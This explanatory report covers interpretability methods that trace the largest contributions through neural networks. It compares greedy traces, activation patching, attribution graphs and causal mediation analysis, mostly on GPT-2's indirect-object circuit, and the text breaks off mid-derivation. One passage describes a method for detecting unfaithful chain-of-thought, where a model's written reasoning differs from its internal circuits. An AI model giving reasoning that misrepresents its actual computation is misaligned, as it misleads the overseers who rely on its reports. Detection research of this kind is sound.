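# When tracing the largest contributions through a neural network misidentifies its causal pathways

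## What does it mean to trace a network's largest contributions?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies numbers from earlier layers by weights set during training and adds up the products. Anyone with access to the network can inspect this arithmetic, but there is too much of it to see directly why the network gave one answer rather than another. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the reasons from the network's internal parts.

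One common method works backwards from an output. A researcher finds the parts of the network that added most to the output, then the parts that added most to those, and so on back to the input. The result is a small graph of parts and connections called a greedy trace. In computer science, a "greedy" procedure takes the best-looking option at each step and never revisits the choice. Researchers often present such a trace as the pathway that produced the output, which is a stronger claim than the method can support.

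### How a transformer builds its output

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every possible next token. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". The gap between these two logits is called the logit difference.

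The network first turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) called an embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions. A head computes a query for the position it is updating, and a key and a value for each position it can draw on. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position, or the more it "attends" to it. The head's output is the weighted mix of the values. An MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero.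 In this report, a component is a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron, treated as one unit.

Tracing depends on how these components connect. Each component adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running sum is the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the stream as a shared channel and notes that, because outputs are added, any component can influence any later one, even one many layers later.

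GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP, and its residual stream is 768 numbers wide. After the last layer, the stream at any position is the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs (leaving aside constant offsets). A head in the tenth layer receives the sum of only the embedding, 108 head outputs and nine MLP outputs.

MLP outputs break down further. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives the basic formula, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes it out neuron by neuron:

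MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the MLP's input, kᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, σ is the non-linear function and vᵢ holds the outgoing weights. Each neuron adds its vector vᵢ to the stream, scaled by its activation.

At the end, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding up the results, so the logit difference splits into one number per component. But before the unembedding, and before each attention layer and MLP, a transformer rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the whole stream (layer normalisation). Tracing methods usually hold that factor at its value on the prompt in question, which keeps the split exact for that prompt.

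### Activation, contribution and effect

A component's activation is the value it takes on a given input. Its contribution is the term it adds to a later sum. Its effect is the change in the output when someone intervenes on the component, for instance by replacing its activation with another value. These quantities can differ even in a network of three neurons.

Neuron A has an activation of 8 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 to the output, so it contributes 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. Neuron B, in the same layer, has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.24, so it contributes 2.4. Neuron C, one layer later, subtracts 5 from A's activation and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its activation is therefore 3, and with a weight of 1 it contributes 3.0. The output is 0.8 + 2.4 + 3.0 = 6.2.

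Setting A to zero removes its own 0.8. It also removes everything from C, because 0 − 5 is negative. The output drops to 2.4, so A's effect is 3.8.

| Neuron | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the output | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| B | 10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

B has the largest activation, C the largest contribution and A the largest effect. The contributions add up to the output, 6.2, but the effects add up to 9.2 because 3.0 of A's effect runs through C and is counted in both effects. An effect also depends on the replacement value. Setting A to 6 instead of zero lowers C to 1 and the output to 4.0, so A's effect is only 2.2.

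The gap between activation and effect also appears in real models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports an experiment on features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. These features were directions in the residual stream found by a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder. The prompt was "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and each feature's effect was measured on the logit of "Sacramento" relative to that of "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers ranked 70th by activation and one for California 97th, yet both were in the top five by effect.

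Ranking features by attribution did much better, with eight of its top ten also in the top ten by effect. Attribution here means a feature's activation multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The slope includes paths through later layers, so attribution estimates the feature's effect rather than its contribution in the narrow sense above. *Scaling Monosemanticity* itself calls the example somewhat cherry-picked.

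### Ablation and activation patching

Measuring an effect requires an intervention. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary because later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, which zero also removes. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts, which removes what varies between those prompts and leaves what they share.

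Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt, called the counterfactual prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". To find the components that handle the landmark, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching a component that handles only English or locations in general should make little difference. A counterfactual prompt in Italian would pick out different components.

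Patching can run in two directions. A researcher can put one counterfactual value into a normal run to see what is lost (the removal effect), or one normal value into a counterfactual run to see what returns (the restoration effect). Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If an output needs two components at once, removing either one breaks it, but restoring either one alone does nothing.

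Both techniques are slow when applied one component at a time, because every intervention requires its own run of the model. Testing each head of GPT-2 small on a single prompt takes 144 extra runs.

### The greedy procedure

A greedy trace avoids those runs because it uses contributions, which a single run determines. Published methods score contributions differently, but the general procedure is as follows.

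1. Choose the output to explain, such as the logit of "Mary" or a logit difference.
2. Write it as a sum of terms, one for each component that adds to it directly.
3. Rank the terms by size. Keep the k largest, or all those above a threshold, and drop the rest.
4. Move to each component kept, and write its input as a sum of terms in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the trace reaches the embeddings of the input tokens.

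In the three-neuron network with k = 2, the first pass keeps C (3.0) and B (2.4) and drops A (0.8). The trace then moves to C, whose only input from another neuron is A's contribution of 8, so it adds A back. With k = 1, the trace contains only C and A. Both traces include A, which has the largest effect on the output despite making the smallest direct contribution. Tracing back layer by layer can therefore find components that ranking direct contributions to the output would miss.

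Some pruning is unavoidable. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a route from the embedding to the output can pass through one of 12 heads or continue along the residual stream. That makes 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes, before counting MLPs or the choice of token positions.

The main attraction of tracing is speed. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) obtained their graphs from one forward pass, an ordinary run of the model from input to output. They reported that this took 5 seconds on a task for which an automated patching method had needed 8 minutes. Their method also needs no counterfactual prompt, so a researcher can trace any prediction on any text. Researchers have to design such prompts by hand, and Ferrando and Voita found that conclusions can shift with the design. They applied the same scoring of contributions to 1,000 sentences of web text in Meta's Llama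 2, where patching would have needed a suitable counterfactual prompt for every sentence.

Researchers now trace features as well as attention heads and neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) traces features in a "replacement model", where more interpretable parts replace the original MLPs.

### The standard test case

Checking a trace requires some independent knowledge of how the model does the task. Most of the evidence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task for which researchers have a good part of that knowledge. The model must complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied IOI in GPT-2 small. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

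Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to a circuit, a subgraph of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
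| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using the output of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
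| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the name in the same way but lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little of this work normally, and take over when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues also worked back step by step from the logits, but they chose heads at each step by intervening on them, using a form of patching limited to particular paths. Their method was therefore not a greedy trace in the sense used here, which would choose heads by the size of their contributions. Even so, they found the backup name movers only after ablating all three name movers together and seeing the logit difference fall by just 5%.

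The IOI circuit is an incomplete reference because it covers only attention heads. Ablating any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but ablating all the MLPs after the first destroyed the behaviour. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role to later work. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards, but it remains in use because nothing better has replaced the IOI circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model and the most common benchmark for methods that locate components.

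The main heads are easy to find again. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) patched every head at the final position, and the three name movers, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, had the largest positive effects. The paper also gives another example of high activation with little effect. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 9 and found features that fired strongly when one particular name was the right answer, but ablating fifteen of them together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts.

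At first sight, greedy tracing does reasonably well on this task. Ferrando and Voita's traces consisted largely of heads from the published circuit, but several other heads also appeared in nearly every trace. Comparing the traces with ones from sentences containing three different names removed most of these extra heads, which suggests that they perform general functions that any such sentence requires. They did contribute to the prediction, so it is debatable whether to count them as mistakes.

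"Drives the output" also has more than one meaning. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both kinds of effect for head 9.9 over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Restoring the head in a counterfactual run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Removing it from a normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop. Only the state of the rest of the network differed between the two experiments. A contribution comes from one normal run and contains no information about what the other components would do if that head changed. When does the set of large contributors match the set of components that drive the output?

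## How do published tracing methods decide what to keep?

Tracing methods measure the size of a contribution in different ways, and the choice partly determines whether the largest contributors match the components that drive an output. Some methods compare a term with the vector it feeds into. Others compare it with the logit of one answer, or add up its influence over every route through the network. Methods also differ in how they treat terms that work against the output, so two methods can return different subgraphs for the same run of the same model.

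### Closeness to the sum

Ferrando and Voita treat the model as a graph. Each node is the residual stream at one token position, just after either an attention layer or an MLP. Each edge is an operation that carries information from one node to another. Their algorithm applies the greedy procedure to this graph, starting from the final residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. At each node, it keeps the incoming edges whose importance is above a threshold τ.

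Every node is a sum of incoming vectors, y = z₁ + … + zₘ. The importance of one of them depends on how close it lies to the sum:

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The formula comes from ALTI, an earlier attribution method that then combines these scores across the whole model. Ferrando and Voita use only the scores between neighbouring nodes.

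Suppose the residual stream has two entries and a node receives z₁ = (4, 1), z₂ = (1, 3) and z₃ = (−2, 0). Their sum is y = (3, 4), so ‖y‖₁ = 7.

| Term | Distance to y | 7 minus distance | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = (4, 1) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| z₂ = (1, 3) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.57 |
| z₃ = (−2, 0) | 5 + 4 = 9 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The vector z₃ points against the sum and gets an importance of zero, so no choice of τ can keep it. Yet without z₃, the first entry of y would be 5 instead of 3. The vector z₁ is the largest but ranks second, because its first entry is larger than the first entry of y, which z₃ has reduced. In general, an entry of a term counts in full up to the size of the matching entry of the sum, and for less if it is larger. It counts against the term if it has the opposite sign or is more than twice as large as the sum's entry.

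Attention needs an extra step, because a head mixes information from several tokens. Ferrando and Voita write the output of head h at position p as

Attnʰ = Σⱼ αʰₚⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and αʰₚⱼ is the weight the head gives that position. The function fʰ multiplies xⱼ by the head's value and output matrices, after a layer normalisation with its scaling factor held constant. If the attention weights also stay at the values they took in the run, each term is a linear function of one token's residual stream. At the end of the 14-token sentence about Mary and John, each attention layer of GPT-2 small adds 12 × 14 = 168 such terms to the stream it receives.

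The method scores each term against the stream just after the attention layer, then adds the scores of all heads that link the same two positions. It scores an MLP's output as a single term, and the only other term at that step is the stream that bypasses the MLP. MLPs therefore tend to score higher than single heads. Ferrando and Voita suggest that separate thresholds might help, but they did not test them. They set the threshold τ to 0.03 or 0.04 for IOI in GPT-2 small and to 0.01 in Llama 2.

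Each edge is compared only with other edges into the same node, so the threshold does not account for how much that node matters to the output. With τ = 0.04, an edge with an importance of 0.05 is kept even if its node connects to the output by another edge of 0.05, which makes the product of the two only 0.0025. An edge of 0.03 directly into the final node is dropped.

The algorithm also continues from the whole vector at the far end of an edge, xⱼ. A head may have read only one piece of information from xⱼ, such as the identity of a name, but the next step ranks terms by their closeness to all of xⱼ. The trace can therefore include large terms that the head did not read and omit the small term that it did. The trace also starts from a whole vector, so it describes everything the model has written at that position and does not single out "Mary" over "John".

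### Projection onto the answer

Direct logit attribution instead starts from the answer, scoring each component by its contribution to the logit difference. The unembedding matrix contains one vector u for each token, so the relevant direction is d = u(Mary) − u(John). A component's score is the dot product of its rescaled output with d.

Direct logit attribution is closely related to the logit lens, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes as a projection of intermediate representations into the model's output space. Direct logit attribution projects one component's contribution to a layer's representation instead of the whole representation.

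Suppose the node in the example above is the final residual stream and d = (2, −1). The scores are then:

- z₁: 4 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 7
- z₂: 1 × 2 − 3 × 1 = −1
- z₃: −2 × 2 − 0 × 1 = −4

The logit difference is 7 − 1 − 4 = 2. The vector z₂, which had the highest importance under the proximity rule, pushes the output slightly towards "John". The vector z₃, which had zero importance under that rule, has the second-largest absolute score. A researcher who wants to explain the choice of name has good reason to prefer projection, because it measures what separated the two names, while proximity measures what made up the vector as a whole.

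The researcher still has to decide whether to rank components by signed score or by absolute value. Ranking by signed score selects the components that favour "Mary", while ranking by absolute value also includes components that lower the logit of "Mary", such as the negative name movers of the IOI circuit.

Direct logit attribution covers only what components write straight to the output. To turn it into a trace, the researcher needs a new direction for each component kept. For an attention head with fixed weights, this is d carried back through the head's output and value matrices. If an earlier component wrote a vector z at position j, its contribution to the head's score is

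αʰₚⱼ (z Wʰ) · d

where Wʰ combines the two matrices and the layer-normalisation factors are left out. For a single MLP neuron, the direction is its vector of incoming weights, and the neuron's input splits into one dot product per earlier component. Unlike the proximity rule, this recursion follows only what the component read.

A whole MLP layer has no such direction because its neurons apply a non-linear function, so a tracer has to work with single neurons or replace the layer with something easier to split. The direction for a head shows what the head moved from "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but it leaves out the queries and keys that made the head attend to "Mary". A method called ACC++ traces those.

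### Shares of the output in image classifiers

Researchers who test image classifiers arrived at similar rules by borrowing the idea of an execution path from software engineering, where it shows which parts of a program's code ran. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) extract an "effective path", starting at the neuron for the predicted class. Each input to that neuron contributes its value times its weight, and the method keeps the fewest inputs whose contributions add up to at least a fraction θ of the neuron's total. It then does the same for every neuron it has kept, back to the first layer.

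If a neuron's total is 10 and the products are 6, 3, 2 and −1, then θ = 0.5 keeps only the 6, and θ = 0.8 keeps the 6 and the 3. The −1 is never kept, because it would move the sum away from the target. This method is the closest in this section to the general greedy procedure.

Qiu and colleagues wanted to detect adversarial images, which contain small changes that make a network misclassify them. They found that these images activate different paths from normal ones. With θ = 0.5, the combined paths of all training images covered 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits, and 41.7% in the much larger Inception-v4. Accuracy fell as soon as the researchers switched off parts of the path, which suggests that the paths contain parts the network needs. But a detector can work with incomplete paths, as long as they differ between normal and adversarial images.

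Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, score the whole network before they drop anything. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output logit back through the layers and divides it among the neurons. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the rule as

Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ xᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

Here xⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is its weight to neuron k in the next layer, and R is relevance. Each neuron passes down all the relevance it receives, so the relevances in every layer add up to the output logit.

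Both groups then keep, in each layer, the smallest set of neurons with positive relevance whose total exceeds a fraction α of that logit. Suppose the logit is 10 and a layer's relevances are 8, 5, 1 and −4. The method keeps only the first neuron when α = 0.7, and the first two, which add up to 13, when α = 1. Setting α to 1 therefore does not keep every neuron with positive relevance, because negative relevances lower the target.

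Relevance reaches a neuron through every later layer, so a neuron that feeds many modest contributors can build up a high score. But the relevance rule chooses which neurons to keep separately in each layer, and it does not require them to have strong connections with one another. In an effective path, a neuron gets a score only if it feeds a neuron that the method has already kept.

Xie and colleagues checked their selections by setting neurons to zero. The results for VGG16, a standard image classifier, were quite different on two datasets. The ImageNet version distinguished only ten classes.

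| Training data | α | Neurons kept per layer | Predictions changed by zeroing the kept neurons | Predictions changed by zeroing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 10.2% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.9 | 65.9% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The last column is more informative, because zeroing the most relevant tenth of every layer would probably disrupt most networks. On CIFAR-10, a small set of neurons was nearly enough to preserve the prediction. On ImageNet, raising α from 0.7 to 0.9 added about a quarter of all neurons without reducing the number of changed predictions, so keeping a high share of the relevance did not guarantee keeping an equally high share of the behaviour.

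Hashemifar and colleagues use the same selection to look for faults. They compare how often the kept neurons are active when the classifier is right and when it is wrong, and rank the neurons by how strongly they are associated with errors.

### Influence through the whole graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid the problem of non-linear MLPs by replacing them with a cross-layer transcoder. *Circuit Tracing* trains this separate network to approximate the MLPs' outputs with sparsely active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of test prompts.

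To trace a prompt, the researchers therefore add back the missing part of each MLP output as an "error node". They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The resulting model matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but may produce it by a different mechanism.

The weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between the two features, through the residual stream and through attention heads with fixed weights. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, so the split is exact, as in direct logit attribution.

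*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) creates feature nodes only for features with an activation above zero. A feature that stayed at zero because another one suppressed it is therefore absent from the graph, even if its inactivity explains the answer. The method compares a model's internal circuits with its written reasoning. Because tracing every token of a long text takes a lot of computation, it first selects a few tokens per sentence, which narrows the graph further. It selects tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain and whose replacement changes what follows. Unlike the tracing itself, this selection step intervenes on the text.

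Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of edges. *Circuit Tracing* gives the following pruning procedure:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide the weights of the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
3. Add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its edges: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
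4. Read off each node's influence on the output logits, weighted by the probabilities of those logits.
5. Rank the nodes and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence.
6. Score each remaining edge by its weight in A times the influence of the node it feeds, and keep those that account for about 98% of the total.

This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. On one prompt, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% expanded the graph from 55 nodes to 236. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same thresholds, 80% and 98%.

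A graph of five features shows how this differs from a local choice. Features P, Q and R contribute 5, 3 and −2 to a logit of 6. P receives 3 from feature T and 2 from feature S. S is also the only contributor to Q, which receives 3, and to R, which receives 2. A greedy trace that keeps only the largest contributor at each step picks P and then T, and misses S.

Under the global rule, the edges from P, Q and R to the logit become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The influence of T is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The influence of S is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7, the highest of the five features.

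The example also shows the effect of dropping the signs in step 1. If each feature passes on its input unchanged, setting S to zero removes 2 from P, 3 from Q and all of R's −2, so the logit falls by 3. Setting T to zero also lowers the logit by 3, but S has more than twice T's influence because its route through R counts as support for the output. The 80% threshold then removes R, so in the remaining graph S appears only to raise the logit.

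*Circuit Tracing* mentions setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. In the example, this would give S an influence of 0.625 and T 0.375, which is still unequal. The signs are missing only from the calculation that decides what stays in the graph, and the finished graphs distinguish positive from negative edges. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative ones to "football".

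Later work has largely kept this calculation. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it, again with absolute values, to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps the smallest set of features that accounts for 95% of absolute influence, typically 200–700 out of 600–5,000. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops every edge whose absolute weight is below a small cut-off, wherever the edge leads, instead of pruning globally. Human experts then derive the final circuit.

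Anthropic's method becomes greedier on long prompts. The researchers can build the graph backwards from the output, each time expanding the nodes with the most estimated influence so far, instead of computing the full graph and then pruning it. The estimate omits routes through nodes they have not yet expanded. A feature like S, which depends on several smaller routes, could therefore rank too low when they choose which nodes to expand.

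There is some evidence that following indirect routes helps. On 20 prompts, Anthropic's researchers ablated every feature in turn and measured the change in the model's output. Influence predicted the size of the change better than a feature's direct edge to the logit, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. For pairs of features, influence and the size of the ablation effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. This test compared only sizes, since influence has no sign. The researchers keep attention weights fixed in their interventions, so these experiments leave out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

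The table compares the five rules. Each can be applied to a single prompt or image, but none measures what happens when a component changes.

| Method | What it scores | Local or global choice | Negative terms | Attention patterns | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | Closeness of a term to the vector it feeds | Local, with a threshold at each node | Zero importance if the term points against the sum | Fixed | Not needed, but useful for comparison |
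| Recursive direct logit attribution | Projection onto the answer, then onto what each kept component read | Local | Kept only when ranking by absolute value | Fixed, unless queries and keys are traced too | Not needed, though a logit difference requires a wrong answer |
| Effective path | Input value times weight | Local | Never kept | Not applicable to the classifiers tested | Not needed |
| Cumulative relevance | Share of the output passed back through all later layers | Global scores, with a separate cut in each layer | Never kept | Not applicable to the classifiers tested | Not needed |
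| Attribution graph | Feature activation times linear weight, combined over all paths | Usually global | Counted as positive in the ranking, with signs shown on the edges | Fixed | Not needed |

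## What makes a pathway causal?

A contribution describes what happened in one run of a network, while a causal claim concerns what would have happened if something had been different. Causal mediation analysis, a set of methods from statistics and epidemiology, makes such claims precise by quantifying how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself help or hinder their recovery. The drug is the cause, recovery is the outcome and aspirin is a mediator. In a language model, the cause is the choice of prompt, the outcome is a number such as the logit difference, and the mediator is a component of the model.

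### Total, removal and restoration effects

Let a be the normal prompt, a′ the counterfactual prompt and M a component. Y(a) is the output on the normal prompt and M(a) is the component's activation there. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the normal prompt when a researcher gives M the value it takes on the counterfactual prompt. The total effect of changing the prompt is

total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)

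Activation patching measures the part that involves M, in one of two directions:

removal effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

restoration effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

Giving a component the value it already has changes nothing, so Y(a, M(a)) is just Y(a), and Y(a′, M(a′)) is Y(a′). Subtracting the restoration effect from the removal effect then leaves

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

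The interaction is the part of M's effect that depends on the other components. If M changes the output by the same amount whatever the others do, the interaction is zero and the direction of patching makes no difference.

Suppose M adds 3 to a sum on the normal prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, while the other components together add 4 on the normal prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. In one network, a later layer passes on the sum, capped at 5. In another, the later layer passes on only the part of the sum above 4.

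| | Sum | Output with a ceiling of 5 | Output above a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y(a′) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal effect | | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Restoration effect | | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Interaction | | −2 | 3 |

M contributes 3 to the same sum in both networks, so a greedy trace that ranks the terms of that sum would treat it identically. In the network with the ceiling, M can restore much of the output by itself, but removing it changes the output little. In the network with the threshold, the output requires M, but M alone restores none of it.

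The total effect is the sum of the restoration effect, the interaction and a direct effect, Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), which bypasses M. With the ceiling, this gives 3 − 2 + 4 = 5. With the threshold, the restoration and direct effects are both zero, so the interaction accounts for the entire total effect of 3. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of the same pattern, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works against the disease without the other.

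Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, contrast two kinds of damage. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, but in their simplified account the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. The damage therefore leads to disease only while its cause is present, which makes the effect an interaction. High radiation exposure, by contrast, can permanently damage the gonads and cause infertility long after the exposure has ended. Ikram and VanderWeele argue that researchers should study interactions to learn about biology instead of treating them as a statistical nuisance.

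Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the restoration effect, but the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele (2013) uses it for the removal effect and calls the restoration effect the "pure indirect effect". Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues follow VanderWeele's convention.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, describe the removal effect as a measure of necessity and the restoration effect as a measure of sufficiency. A researcher who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know what is necessary for it, while one who wants to bring it about needs to know what is sufficient. A single contribution cannot measure both necessity and sufficiency when they differ.

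### Effects along a path

A trace is a claim about routes through a network, and the corresponding concept in mediation analysis is the path-specific effect. Before Pearl's paper, researchers usually isolated a direct effect by holding all the intermediate variables constant. This method could not isolate an indirect effect, because holding variables constant does not stop the cause from acting directly on the outcome.

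Pearl's solution was to switch off paths instead of fixing variables. Suppose X affects Z, Z affects W and W affects Y, while X also affects W directly and Z also affects Y directly. To find the effect along X → Z → W → Y alone, let X change but feed old values into the other two connections:

- W is calculated from the new value of Z and the old value of X.
- Y is calculated from the new value of W and the old value of Z.

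Z now has to take two values at once, a new one for W and an old one for Y. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call such a variable a recanting witness because it takes different values on different paths, like a witness who changes their story. In general, a variable R (other than the cause itself) is a recanting witness if an active path leads from the cause to R, and both an active path and a switched-off path lead from R to the outcome.

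One example is AZT, a drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and indirectly through the antibiotics patients take for it. To switch off only the route through antibiotics, we would need to know how patients would do with the pneumonia they get on AZT but the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This makes pneumonia a recanting witness. Headaches don't cause this problem in this model because they affect survival only through painkillers.

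Avin and colleagues proved that experiments on a population cannot determine a path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness. The reason is that such experiments never show both responses of the same person. Imagine two groups of three patients:

- In one group, Ann gets pneumonia only without the drug, and Ben and Carl get it only with the drug.
- In the other group, Ann gets pneumonia either way, Ben gets it only with the drug, and Carl never gets it.

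A trial would find the same rates in both groups, two in three with the drug and one in three without. Yet the drug changes the outcome for everyone in one group and for only one person in the other. The proof uses a pair of models with this structure.

Recanting witnesses occur throughout a transformer. The residual stream that enters a layer is the input to every head in that layer and also continues past them to later layers. To isolate what passes through one head, a researcher has to give that head the stream from one prompt and the rest of the network the stream from the other. As Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out, every component therefore has a bypass. For a head, the bypass is the incoming stream and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. For an MLP in GPT-2, it is the stream that the MLP reads and adds to.

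The proof by Avin and colleagues is less of an obstacle here than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same model on both prompts, save every activation and recombine them freely to compute any path-specific effect exactly. The researcher still has to choose which values the bypass should carry while M changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the restoration effect equals the path-specific effect through M with the bypass held at its counterfactual values. The removal effect, which they describe as the default measure of importance in transformers, equals that quantity plus the interaction. It correctly measures what the network would lose in its normal state, but it is not a property of M alone.

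### How large the interaction can be

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues also derive a limit on the size of the interaction. Let h and h′ be M's outputs on the normal and counterfactual prompts, and let r and r′ be what the bypass carries. The rest of the network turns the residual stream z into an output Ψ(z). The four runs then give Ψ(r + h), Ψ(r + h′), Ψ(r′ + h) and Ψ(r′ + h′), which are the values of Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M = h − h′ and δ_B = r − r′.

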